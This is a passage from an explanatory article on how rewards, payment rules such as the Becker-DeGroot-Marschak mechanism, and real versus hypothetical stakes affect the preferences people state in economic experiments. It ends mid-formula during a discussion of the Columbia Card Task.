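# How rewards, competition and game-like framing change the preferences people state in experiments

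## What a preference experiment measures, and how incentives enter

Economists, psychologists and market researchers run experiments to find out what people prefer. Often they have no other way to find out, because there is no market for the thing they are studying, such as a cleaner river or a product nobody has made yet. An elicitation experiment asks people to choose, rate, rank or price options so that the researcher can infer their preferences. The preferences people report or show in response are called stated preferences. Many economists use that term only for answers without consequences, but the wider sense, which includes paid answers, is more useful for studying the effects of payment.

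Researchers often reward participants for their answers. They might give participants the item they chose, pay a bonus, give a prize to the best participant or award points in a game. People respond to the reward as well as to the question, so the same person can give different answers under different rewards.

### Four ways to ask about a mug

If a woman would pay at most $7.50 for a coffee mug, that price is her willingness to pay. The researcher does not know it.

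In a binary choice, the researcher lets a participant either buy a mug for $6 or keep the $6. If she buys it, the mug is worth at least $6 to her, but the choice doesn't show how much more. A rating is quicker. If she rates the mug 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, the researcher can compare that with her rating of a teapot. But her 7 and a neighbor's 7 may mean different things, and neither shows what the person would give up for the mug. The researcher can also ask for the highest price she would pay, which gives the number in one step if she knows it and is willing to tell.

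A multiple price list is a table of paired options in which one feature changes row by row. For example, each row might offer a choice between buying a mug and keeping the money, with the price rising from $1 to $10. A participant who buys in the first seven rows and declines in the last three values the mug at between $7 and $8. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy describes a popular version by Holt and Laury, in which each row pairs a safer lottery with a riskier one and the row where a person switches measures their tolerance for risk. Some participants, often many, switch more than once, so no single value fits their answers.

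All four tasks measure a preference under the conditions of the task. Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Preferences and constraints*, take preferences to be the importance, often ranked, that people give to things or actions, and they point out that social obligations hide some of them. Someone who would rather keep her money may have to share it when a relative asks. An anonymous game, in which she divides a sum with a stranger who cannot reply, removes that pressure. In Fiji, Gervais did the opposite and showed players photographs of people from their own community. They were both more generous and more punitive than players in games with anonymous recipients. It would be odd to call one set of answers real and the other false, since the two games asked about different things. (Whether preferences hold still long enough for anyone to measure them is a further problem.)

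### Stakes and honest answers

Stakes are real if an answer can change what the person receives or pays, and hypothetical if it cannot. A researcher can also create stakes in between by announcing that one answer in ten will count. Hypothetical bias is the difference between answers given under hypothetical and real stakes. If people name $8 on average for an imaginary sale of the mug and $6 for an actual sale, the bias is $2.

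How much that matters depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, separates studies that estimate the average itself, which he calls elicitation experiments, from studies that estimate the effect of an intervention, such as a sustainability label on a food product. If people overstate what they would pay by $2 both with and without the label, the errors cancel and the estimated effect of the label is right. The averages can also look fine while the estimated effect is wrong.

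A payment rule is incentive compatible if a person who understands it does best by answering truthfully. Real stakes alone do not ensure this. Suppose the researcher sells the mug at whatever price the woman names, as long as it beats a secret minimum. If the mug is worth $7.50 to her, she gains nothing by paying $7.50, so she does better to say $5 and hope that it beats the minimum. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule, the standard example for named prices, a random draw sets the price and her answer determines only whether she buys. With a price list, the researcher usually draws one row at random and carries out the choice she made there.

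### Choice precision

People are not perfectly consistent, even about mugs. Davidson and Marschak began from the observation, which they took from both common experience and experiment, that a person does not always choose the same way from the same options. Researchers therefore model the probability of a choice. In the logit form of the random utility model, the probability of choosing A over B is

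P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options, or how much the person values each, and exp is the exponential function. λ (lambda) is choice precision, meaning how closely choices follow the difference in utility. If A is buying the mug at $6, B is keeping the money, and utility is measured in dollars, then uA − uB is 7.50 − 6, or 1.50. With λ at 0, the woman chooses at random, buying 50% of the time. She buys 57% of the time with λ at 0.2, 82% at 1, and 99% at 3.

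The formula comes from a simple model. Each time she chooses, a random disturbance raises or lowers the utility of each option, and she takes the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a double exponential distribution, their difference follows a logistic curve, which gives the formula. Larger disturbances mean a lower λ.

Choices identify only the product of λ and the utility difference. A person who picks the mug over a teapot 82% of the time may like the mug slightly better and choose carefully, or like it much better and choose carelessly. If λ stays the same from one price to the next, an experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by varying the price. The price at which the person buys exactly half the time is the price at which uA equals uB, whatever the value of λ.

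On a price list, carelessness adds noise and also pulls the average answer toward the middle of whatever list the researcher chose. The woman with a value of $7.50 buys the mug in seven rows out of ten when she pays attention. If she ticks boxes at random, she buys in five on average, so her answers understate her value. Someone with a value of $2.50 should buy in two rows, but carelessness would move him toward five as well, so his answers would overstate his value.

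### Three ways an incentive can change an answer

An incentive can change how carefully people answer, reward them for giving an untrue answer, or change what they want.

Economists usually defend payment on the grounds that it increases care, meaning that real money makes people think and so raises λ. A fair amount of evidence supports this. In 1993 Smith and Walker surveyed 31 studies, and in virtually all of them answers clustered more tightly around the theoretical prediction when stakes were real. But Fitzgerald notes that studies measure this tightening in different ways and typically give no standard error for it, so some of it may be chance. Thinking longer also doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. Gneezy cites an experiment in Nairobi by Enke and colleagues in which stakes above a month's pay raised response times by 40% but improved performance on the reasoning tasks only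 marginally or not at all.

Misreporting is different because the person may know her preference well. For example, a buyer who values a mug at $7.50 may say $5. People can also misreport when answering unpaid questions. As Pisor and colleagues put it, saying that one always shares is much cheaper than giving up half a day's wages to do so. The reward for such an answer is the researcher's good opinion, and when the stakes are real, the person must give up money to earn it. A prize for giving the same answer as other participants can also lead people to misreport. Thinking more carefully does not help in these cases, because the harder a person thinks about a rule that rewards a false answer, the more reliably she will give one.

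Rewards can also alter the preference itself. Someone who enjoys puzzles may lose interest once a researcher pays for each solution, because the payment turns a pleasant challenge into a transaction. Economists and psychologists call it "crowding out" when a payment weakens a non-monetary motive. A reward can presumably strengthen a preference too, if a mug won in a contest means more to its winner than the same mug from a shelf.

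In the logit formula, how carefully a person answers affects λ. A reward worth r dollars for answering "A" adds r to the difference uA − uB, while a change in what the person wants alters uA or uB directly. A $2 reward for choosing the mug and a $2 rise in how much the person likes the mug therefore produce the same choices, and a researcher who has only one set of answers cannot tell them apart.

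### Why economists pay for choices

Economists' practice of paying participants grew out of a dispute about an experiment in which nobody received anything. Around 1930, Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had many discussions with the economist Henry Schultz about measuring utility. They came to focus on whether an experiment could trace indifference curves, which join bundles of goods a person likes equally well. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone attributed the attempt partly to his belief that economics could and should be an experimental science.

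Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, reconstructs what he did. A woman considered a bundle such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes and compared it with more than 200 other combinations, all of them imaginary. Thurstone marked the bundles she preferred with a plus and the ones she liked less with a minus, and drew the curve that best divided the two fields. He assumed that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of quantity, so that along each curve

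k1 log x1 + k2 log x2 = constant

where x1 and x2 are the quantities of the two goods and k1 and k2 are the weights the person gives them. He estimated the weights from choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats, then used them to predict choices between shoes and overcoats. The predictions fitted well, and he published the result in 1931.

Economists mostly ignored Thurstone's experiment or objected that its choices were hypothetical. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman made the fullest case against it in 1942. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, quotes their requirement that in a satisfactory experiment "the subject give actual reactions to actual stimuli." They thought that even an honest, careful subject in so artificial a situation could not know what she would choose in a real one, and would systematize her answers into something plausible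 but spurious. Thurstone's good fit does not answer this objection, because a subject who settled on a private rule for trading hats against shoes would also produce smooth curves. In the logit model, her λ would be high, but the utilities would be ones she had made up for the experiment.

Wallis and Friedman doubted that real goods would solve the problem. They imagined a child who chooses between combinations of candy and ice cream and has to eat the chosen one. The researcher would have to repeat the offers day after day, and by the time there was enough data, the child's tastes would have changed. In 1951 Rousseas and Hart tried to answer them by having students rank combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon, on the condition that each student eat everything he chose. Moscati suspects that nobody served the breakfasts, because the published study doesn't describe anyone eating.

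In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee reported an experiment in which people accepted or refused gambles for real cash. They used each person's choices among simple gambles to build a utility curve, then used the curve to predict that person's choices among more complicated ones. They judged the results less good than they had hoped but right in general direction. Friedman and Wallis had both taken part in the discussions behind the design. According to Fitzgerald, most experimental economists were paying participants for their choices by the end of the 1950s.

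Vernon Smith gave the practice its theory in *Experimental economics* (1976). In his method, called induced value, the experimenter creates the value instead of trying to discover it. An experimenter could replace the mug with a token and promise to buy it back for $7.50. Everyone then knows what the token is worth, so if a participant names $5 for it, the gap must come from the method or from the participant's handling of it. Smith compared the arrangement to a share certificate, which has value only because of the rights attached to it. Gneezy lists the conditions as monotonicity (people want more of the reward), salience (the reward depends on what they do) and dominance (it outweighs their other motives). Smith thought unpaid role-playing could sometimes work, but he expected the resulting values to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs," and he warned that people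 soon have enough of "point" profits.

Induced value suits market experiments, where the researcher wants to control what buyers and sellers are after, but it is poorly suited to studying preferences. A token with a fixed cash value is good for testing a measuring method, but it cannot show how much people value a mug. The dominance condition also requires money to outweigh other motives, including those that a study of generosity or taste is meant to measure.

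Psychologists mostly kept giving participants a flat fee or course credit, according to Hertwig and Ortmann's *Experimental practices in economics* (2001). Hertwig and Ortmann wanted them to try performance-based pay alongside their usual practice, partly because it makes clear to participants that they should do as well as they can. Among the psychologists who objected, Kühberger argued that decision making is hypothetical "to its very core," presumably because anyone who decides has to imagine consequences that have not happened yet. *Financial incentives do not pave the road to good experimentation* (2001), a reply to Hertwig and Ortmann, warned that payment can distort how people see the task and impair their performance.

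Neither camp had much direct evidence. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed 186 studies from a leading journal of decision research, and Gneezy points out that only ten of them had systematically compared payment with non-payment. Five of the ten found that payment had no significant main effect on performance. Performance here means closeness to a correct answer, but when people say how much they like a mug, the researcher has no correct answer to check against.

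## Payment rules that make honesty pay, and how people misread them

Someone who has to pay whatever price they name for a mug has a reason to name less than it is worth to them. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a payment rule that removes this reason, and experimenters still use it widely to measure willingness to pay. The logic is sound, but many participants don't understand it, and researchers who assume they do will mistake their errors for preferences.

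### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule

The rule has three steps.

1. The participant names the highest price she would pay for the mug. This is her bid.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, for example from $0 to $10 with every price equally likely.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at the drawn price. If it is higher, she keeps her money and gets no mug.

Her bid decides whether she buys but has no effect on the price. Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her and she considers bidding $4. If the drawn price is below $4, she buys at that price whether she bids $4 or $6. If it is above $6, she doesn't buy with either bid. The bids lead to different results only when the price is between $4 and $6, and then bidding $4 makes her miss a mug she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Bidding $8 instead of $6 changes the result only when the price is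 between $6 and $8, and then she overpays. The same argument works for any value and any bid, so bidding honestly never leaves her worse off than another bid and sometimes leaves her better off. She doesn't need to know how likely each price is.

How much better is it? A bid of $6 buys the mug 60% of the time at an average price of $3, so the expected gain is 0.6 × $3, or $1.80. A bid of $4 gives 0.4 × ($6 − $2), or $1.60, and a bid of $8 gives 0.8 × ($6 − $4), also $1.60. For any bid b between $0 and $10,

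expected gain = 1.80 − (b − 6)² / 20

A $2 misreport in either direction therefore costs only 20 cents, and a $1 misreport costs 5 cents. If a bid far from the best one costs the bidder only pennies, researchers can't conclude much from it. The economist Glenn Harrison made this complaint about auction experiments in 1989 and later about the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule. Researchers can raise the cost by drawing prices from a narrower range (halving the width doubles the cost), but the range has to include the participants' values, which the researchers are trying to find out.

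Sellers can use the rule too. An owner names the lowest price she would accept, called her ask, and sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as her ask.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For each bidder, the highest rival bid replaces the randomly drawn price, so the same proof applies, although some people bid too much because they want to win. Goethe tried something similar in 1797, when he asked a publisher to bid for his poem *Hermann and Dorothea* and left a sealed minimum price with his lawyer. If the bid beat the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum. The plan was good, but the lawyer told the publisher what the minimum was.

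### A card worth $2

To check whether people answer honestly, researchers need to know the honest answer. They can know it by setting an item's value themselves, which is called inducing a value. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave each participant a card and promised to buy it back for $2. The participant named an asking price. If a randomly drawn price was at least that high, she received the drawn price, and otherwise she received $2. The best asking price is $2, since nobody should sell a $2 card for $1.50 or turn down $2.50 for it. The participants had no training, and only 16.7% of them named a price within 5 cents of $2.

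Cason and Plott concluded that many of the others had taken the rule for a first-price auction, in which a seller receives her own ask. Someone who believes this has good reason to ask for more than $2. If prices run from $0 to $6, she would think an ask of b sells with probability (6 − b)/6 and brings her b − 2 dollars more than the card is worth, so her best ask would be $4. Under this belief, the best ask is always halfway between the card's value and the top of the price range. Asks did rise when the range was wider, which should make no difference to someone who understands the rule. Participants did better with a second card, but most still asked for the wrong amount.

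The same mistake with a real mug would look like an unusual preference. Suppose everyone values the mug at $6, prices run from $0 to $10, and everyone wrongly expects to pay or receive the price they name. Owners would ask for $8 and buyers would bid $3. A researcher who treated these answers as true values would conclude that owning a mug adds $5 to its value. Behavioral economists call this pattern the endowment effect and explain it with the theory that people feel losses more than gains. In this example, however, the whole gap comes from misreading the rule.

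In *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) repeated the card task online with 2,575 people. Each person priced six cards, worth $1 or $3, with prices running up to $4, $5 or $6. Only 15.5% of asks were exactly right. Their regression estimates imply the following average asks for participants who were certain to be paid for one random card.

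| Card's value | Top of price range | Average ask | Best ask under the first-price misreading | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | $1.48 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $5 | $1.67 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| $1 | $6 | $1.90 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| $3 | $4 | $2.71 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| $3 | $5 | $2.92 | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| $3 | $6 | $3.17 | $4.50 | $3.00 |

Asks also rose with the price range here, but carelessness can explain most of the increase, because it pulls asks toward the middle of the range, as it does on a price list. The $3 card with prices up to $4 is the most useful test, because the misreading would push asks up toward $3.50 while carelessness would pull them down toward $2. The average ask was $2.71.

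Drichoutis and colleagues also estimated that 3.8% of choices fit the first-price misreading, which is hard to reconcile with Cason and Plott's diagnosis. One possible reason is that the online participants had to answer comprehension questions and received an explanation for each wrong answer, which may have corrected the misreading without making people accurate. Either way, a researcher who used these asks as values would overvalue the cheap card by half or more. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) sets out further tests of how the price range and the true value's position within it affect bids.

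### The binarized scoring rule for beliefs

A person's choice depends on what she expects as well as what she wants, so researchers often pay people to state their beliefs too. The older quadratic scoring rule pays less as the square of the error grows. Someone who dislikes risk can make her payment steadier by reporting a probability closer to 50% than she believes. Hossain and Okui introduced *The Binarized Scoring Rule* in 2013 to solve this problem. Their rule varies the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid. There are only two possible outcomes, so anyone who prefers the better one should maximize her chance of getting it.

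Suppose a computer picks a red or a blue urn, and a participant reports q as the probability that it picked red. If it picked red, she wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If it picked blue, she wins with probability 1 − q². When the true probability of red is π, her overall chance of winning is

π[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − π)(1 − q²) = 1 − π(1 − π) − (q − π)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and that term is smallest when q equals π. If π is 0.8, she has an 84% chance of winning the prize when she reports 0.8 and an 83% chance when she reports 0.7. With an $8 prize, reporting 0.7 costs her 8 cents on average.

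Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, used this setup with students in Pittsburgh. They told participants the true probability, so an honest participant only had to repeat it. They also told everyone that honesty gave them the best chance of winning the prize. One group learned how the payment worked and saw on the screen, for every report they considered, their chance of winning with each urn. This group gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in a group of 60 that saw none of these numbers. Only one person in the second group asked for the details at the end.

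The false reports of the informed group tended toward 50%. One participant explained that a report of 50% gave her a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked, so she mostly stuck to it. An honest report of 80% would have given her a 96% chance with one urn and a 36% chance with the other. She was avoiding the 36%, which makes no sense if she cares only about winning, because the honest report wins more often overall.

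To test how much of this came from difficulty with arithmetic, Danz and colleagues gave a third group a calculator that combined the two chances into one. False reports fell to 32.5%, and the lean toward 50% disappeared. A fourth group began without the numbers and learned their chances of winning from feedback after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When other participants chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no question about beliefs, a large majority did not choose the best pair, so the wording of the belief question can't be the whole problem.

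Such errors can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter tournaments more often than women, which had found that men were more overconfident. They found the same gap in confidence when they hid the payment details, but it disappeared when they showed the details, presumably because confident participants then gave answers closer to the middle.

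These results don't show that people answer more honestly when nobody pays them, because the group without details still knew that $8 was at stake and had been told by the experimenters that honesty was the best policy. The task was also unusually easy, since participants only had to repeat a probability they had been given. When they had to revise the probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn, the gap between the groups was smaller. Still, the results undermine the usual reason for using the rule, which is that people who see the incentives will respond by telling the truth. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed other tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest answers.

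Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon tested two of the complex rules online against asking people, without any incentive, what they believed. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretical advantages of the complex rules did not always produce better data. The question remains open, because several earlier studies had found that paid belief questions did better than unpaid ones.

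### Paying for one answer out of many

Experiments usually contain more than one question, and paying for every answer can make later answers depend on earlier ones. If a participant chose a mug in the first question, a second mug may be worth much less to her. In a financial example from Ohio State University, someone who hates risk might prefer a treasury bill to any single stock, yet pick the stock every time in a series of such choices, because a portfolio of many stocks may carry little risk. Economists call this a portfolio effect.

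Random problem selection prevents a participant from ending up with two mugs. She answers every question, but the researcher draws one at random, and only that answer determines what she receives.

Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy, in *Incentives in Experiments* (2018), showed that random problem selection is incentive compatible under a condition called monotonicity. A participant's answers form a kind of lottery ticket, which pays her first answer if the researcher draws question 1, her second if the researcher draws question 2, and so on. Monotonicity means that replacing any prize on the ticket with one she likes better gives her a ticket she likes better. If she answers honestly, the ticket already has her favorite available prize for every question, so any lie would replace a prize with one she likes less and make the ticket worse for her.

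Some people's attitudes to risk may violate this assumption, even though it seems hard to deny. Suppose a woman prefers $1.50 for sure to an 80% chance of $2.50 because she likes certainty. If the question is one of five, with one picked at random for payment, and she thinks of the whole experiment as a single gamble, she is comparing a 20% chance of $1.50 with a 16% chance of $2.50. Since neither is certain, she may prefer the larger prize, and her answer would differ from what she would choose if this were the only question. This problem doesn't arise if she treats each question as though it were the only one, which economists call isolation.

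A third experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues suggests that most people do consider each choice in isolation. Participants who knew that one of five choices would count took a sure $1.50 over an 80% chance of $2.50 in 59% of cases. Only 27% preferred a 25% chance of $1.50 to a 20% chance of $2.50, which is the same choice with both probabilities divided by four. If participants had merged the five questions into one gamble, the $1.50 would no longer have been certain and would presumably have lost much of its appeal.

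Isolation can also fail for reasons unrelated to payment. Freeman and Mayraz (2019) found that people took more risks when a choice appeared in a list than when it appeared alone, even if they knew in advance which choice would count. Brown and Healy (2018) found that showing all the rows of a price list together may distort answers, and that showing them on separate screens in random order may fix this.

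Another scheme, Accumulative Best Choice, carries the option chosen in each question into the next and pays only the final choice. It is incentive compatible for anyone whose preferences are complete and consistent, whether or not they satisfy monotonicity. But Azrieli, Chambers and Healy suspect that more complicated schemes like this would confuse people and lead to more mistakes.

### Does the payment mechanism matter in practice?

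The online card experiment mainly tested this question. Drichoutis and colleagues paid some participants for one random card and others for all six. Among those paid for all six, some had a single random draw that set all the prices and others had a separate draw for each card. Half of those paid for all six received the full sum, and half received one-sixth of it. Each participant's chance of receiving any bonus was also set at 100%, 50%, 1%, 0.2% or zero.

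None of this made a detectable difference. On average, asking prices were off by about half the card's value, and the average error was between 44% and 60% in all 25 groups. With about 100 people per group, the estimates are too rough to rule out moderate differences between any two groups. But participants with no chance of a bonus missed by 55% on average, compared with 51% for those certain to be paid, so real money can't have helped much. We would expect this if people don't know what the best answer is. Money could still matter when people state the value of a mug or a cleaner river, because they may have a reason to exaggerate that they don't have with a $1 card.

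Changing the rule seemed to help more. In a second experiment, participants sold their cards in second-price auctions with four sellers, where the seller with the lowest ask won and received the second-lowest ask. Asks missed by 17% on average, compared with 52% under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule. This comparison favors the auction, because misses were proportionally larger for $1 cards, which made up half the cards in the first experiment and only a quarter in the second. The auction's advantage was large for cheap cards and small for the others. For participants certain to be paid for one random card, regression estimates put the miss for the $1 card at 62% under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule (with prices up to $4) and 27% in the auction, compared with 19% and 14% for the $3 card. The two experiments also used separate samples.

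Paying for every answer did affect some choices between lotteries. In the third experiment, 610 people made five choices between a safer and a riskier option. In two of the five pairs, both options had uncertain prizes and the same probabilities. People chose the safer lottery in these pairs 23.5% of the time when only one choice, picked at random, was paid. When all five choices were paid, with the payoffs divided by five, they chose it 35.6% of the time if a single draw determined the outcome of every lottery and 33% if each lottery had its own draw. The increase to 33% was only weakly significant. When one of the options was a sure amount, the payment method had no clear effect.

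This is a portfolio effect, but it goes the opposite way from the stock example. Five separate draws spread the risk, which should have made participants more willing to gamble, but they were less willing. Drichoutis and colleagues suggest that paying for every choice makes people feel more certain of getting some payment, which brings out their liking for certainty. That may be right, although they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Whatever the cause, paying for every choice instead of one would have led a researcher to conclude that these people disliked risk more.

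### Training, simpler choices and easier rules

Most experimenters respond to misreading by teaching the rule, and Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, include experience among the ways to promote understanding. Teaching can work very well. In *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues tried variants of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule in rural Uganda and found that 86% of participants bid optimally for an item of known value. But the online participants of Drichoutis and colleagues also got worked examples and corrections, and most still failed to state the best ask. It may matter that nobody told them what it was.

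Training has also changed answers about real goods. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) explained the rule in detail and ran paid practice rounds before asking people to price mugs, and the usual gap between owners' and buyers' prices disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and again found no gap for mugs, but found one for lotteries. Misreading the rule therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the endowment effect.

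A second approach is to break the bid into simpler choices with a multiple price list. Each row is an ordinary offer, so participants don't have to work out why their bid should equal their value. However, Brown and colleagues (2023) compared several formats that were equivalent to the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule but easier to think about, and found much the same errors in all of them.

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test of what makes a rule easy. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder has to consider how each bid she could make would turn out against every bid her rivals might make. In a rising auction, a clock shows the price going up and she only has to decide whether to stay in. While the price is below her value, she gains nothing by quitting, and she can't do worse than that by staying in until the price reaches her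 value. She can see this without predicting what the other bidders will do. In Li's experiments, people made far fewer mistakes with the clock than with sealed bids, although the best strategy in both is to bid up to one's value and no further.

An experimenter can run the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule in the same way, by letting the price on the clock rise until the participant quits or it reaches a hidden price. If it reaches the hidden price, she buys at that price. The researcher learns less this way than from a sealed bid, which gives a specific value. If the participant buys the mug at a hidden price of $3, the researcher learns only that it is worth at least $3 to her.

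## Real and hypothetical stakes in choices about risk, delay and sharing

Even a payment rule that everyone understands is worth its cost only if real stakes change people's answers. Experiments on risk, waiting and sharing have mostly found little difference between real and hypothetical payments of a few dollars. The clearest exception is risky choices over large sums, where people are much more cautious when the money is real.

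### Ten choices between two lotteries

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a price list with ten rows. Each row offered a choice between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both lotteries had the same chance of paying their larger prize, and that chance rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

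A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff. If p is the chance of the larger prize, the averages are

safer lottery: 2.00p + 1.60(1 − p) = 1.60 + 0.40p

riskier lottery: 3.85p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 3.75p

| Row | Chance of larger prize | Safer lottery, average | Riskier lottery, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 |
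| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

The two averages are equal when p is about 45%, which falls between rows 4 and 5. A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices and then six risky ones. Someone who makes more than four safe choices gives up money on average to avoid risk. Row 10 has no risk, so everyone should take the $3.85.

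Economists often describe a dislike of risk with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

where x is the prize. A risk-neutral person has an r of 0, and a higher r means more caution. With r at 0.5, utility grows with the square root of the prize. In row 6 the safer lottery still has the higher average square root (1.35 against 1.30), but in row 7 the riskier one does (1.47 against 1.37), so this person makes six safe choices. Multiplying every prize by 20 would not change her answers, because it multiplies the utility of both lotteries by the same number.

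### Multiplying the prizes by 20, 50 and 90

Holt and Laury tested this with 212 people at three universities, mostly students and some business school faculty. Everyone first filled in the list for the small real prizes, knowing that one random row would count. Most then filled it in for imaginary prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, and after that for real prizes of the same size. To enter the real high-stakes round, participants had to give up their first-round winnings so that these would not affect their choices, and all of them agreed.

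People made a little over five safe choices on average with the small real prizes. The table shows their choices with the larger ones.

| Prizes multiplied by | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery | Average safe choices, imaginary | Average safe choices, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

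Of the 93 people who answered both the real and hypothetical versions at 20 times the original prizes, 44 made more safe choices for real money, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. At 90 times the original prizes, only 18 people took part, but 6 of them chose the safer lottery in all of the first nine rows. In row 9, they turned down a lottery with a 90% chance of $346.50 and a 10% chance of $9.

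People's answers to the imaginary questions barely changed as the prizes grew. A researcher who had only those answers would have concluded that the utility function above, with its constant r, describes people well. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended the use of imaginary questions by assuming that "people often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice." Holt and Laury's participants apparently underestimated how cautious they would be.

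To fit the real choices, Holt and Laury used a utility function in which caution grows with the prize. In place of a constant r, it has

r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r)

and their estimates were 0.269 for r and 0.029 for a. The whole expression comes to about 0.3 for a $2 prize and 1.2 for a $180 prize.

Answers about imaginary prizes were somewhat noisier than answers about the largest real ones, but not nearly enough for carelessness to explain the gap of almost two rows between them. Carelessness does pull answers toward the middle of the list, which here is five safe choices. If people would really make seven safe choices but only paid attention when hundreds of dollars were at stake, the averages would look much like those in the table. But careless people also contradict themselves. Someone who ticks boxes at random has only about a 1% chance of never going back from the riskier lottery to the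 safer one. With imaginary prizes, only 8% to 10% of people went back, compared with about 5.5% for the largest real prizes.

The order of the tasks was a more serious problem. Everyone faced the large real prizes after practicing on small ones, so practice could have caused some of the change. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk aversion and incentive effects*, separated the effect of practice from the effect of stakes with 178 people at the University of South Carolina. Some filled in the list at the original prizes and then at ten times those prizes, while others saw only the larger ones. The estimated r was 0.37 for the small prizes and 0.74 for the large prizes after practice, but 0.57 for the large prizes alone. The larger prizes themselves therefore accounted for a little over half of the apparent effect of stakes.

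Holt and Laury, in a 2005 reply also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave each person only one list. With small prizes, people made almost the same average number of safe choices whether the prizes were real (5.7) or imaginary (5.6). Making the prizes 20 times as large raised the average to 6.7 for real prizes but only 5.7 for imaginary ones. The original pattern therefore held up without any practice, though each group had only 36 to 48 people.

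### Later studies of risk

Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, found much less difference between real and imaginary stakes. They recruited 1,480 people online, of whom 821 were customers of a German bank, 244 were professional investors and 415 were students in Innsbruck. Each person did four tasks. They filled in a Holt and Laury list, chose between a gamble and a sure sum that went up or down after each answer, picked one gamble from a menu of six, and decided how much of a budget to put into a risky project. About half, chosen at random, received only a fixed fee, and the rest also received the outcome of one randomly drawn task.

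Of the 12 comparisons (four tasks in each of three groups), 10 showed no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes. In the other two, students and professional investors took less risk with real money on the Holt and Laury list. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, about a quarter of the typical spread between people. Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for making 12 comparisons. But both came from the task in which earlier researchers had found an effect, and they went in the same direction, so it would be rash to attribute them to chance.

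Hackethal and colleagues also invited the students back six months later and switched the payment conditions. The 213 who returned made much the same choices with and without real stakes. In a further test, tripling the students' fixed fee to €9 also made virtually no difference.

These results conflict with Holt and Laury's less than they seem to. Prizes were about three times the original ones on the students' list and about 12 times as large on the investors'. Only one row of one task counted, so each row of the list had a 1 in 40 chance of counting. The bank customers had an average household income of about €4,300 a month, so they had little reason to care much about a €46 prize. Hackethal and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for high stakes. Their samples were also too small to rule out modest effects, especially among the professionals.

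In *Jokers in the deck*, Kapadia, Tang and John (2026) tested whether pay matters in the Columbia Card Task, a game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. A player sees 32 cards lying face down and turns over as many as she likes. Most cards add 10 or 30 points each, but one or three are loss cards, which take away 250 or 750 points and end the round. The researchers had 405 people in the United States play 24 rounds of one of four versions, which differed mainly in when players learned what they had turned over. About half the players earned a bonus of $1 for every 100 points.

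The bonus had no significant effect on the number of cards in any version. In the version without feedback, the estimated averages were 13.2 cards with the bonus and 12.7 without it. In the version that revealed each card immediately, they were 9.3 and 10.1.

Most people played badly either way. With n cards left, one of them a loss card, and 10 points for each gain, the next card brings on average

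(10(n − 1) − 250) / n

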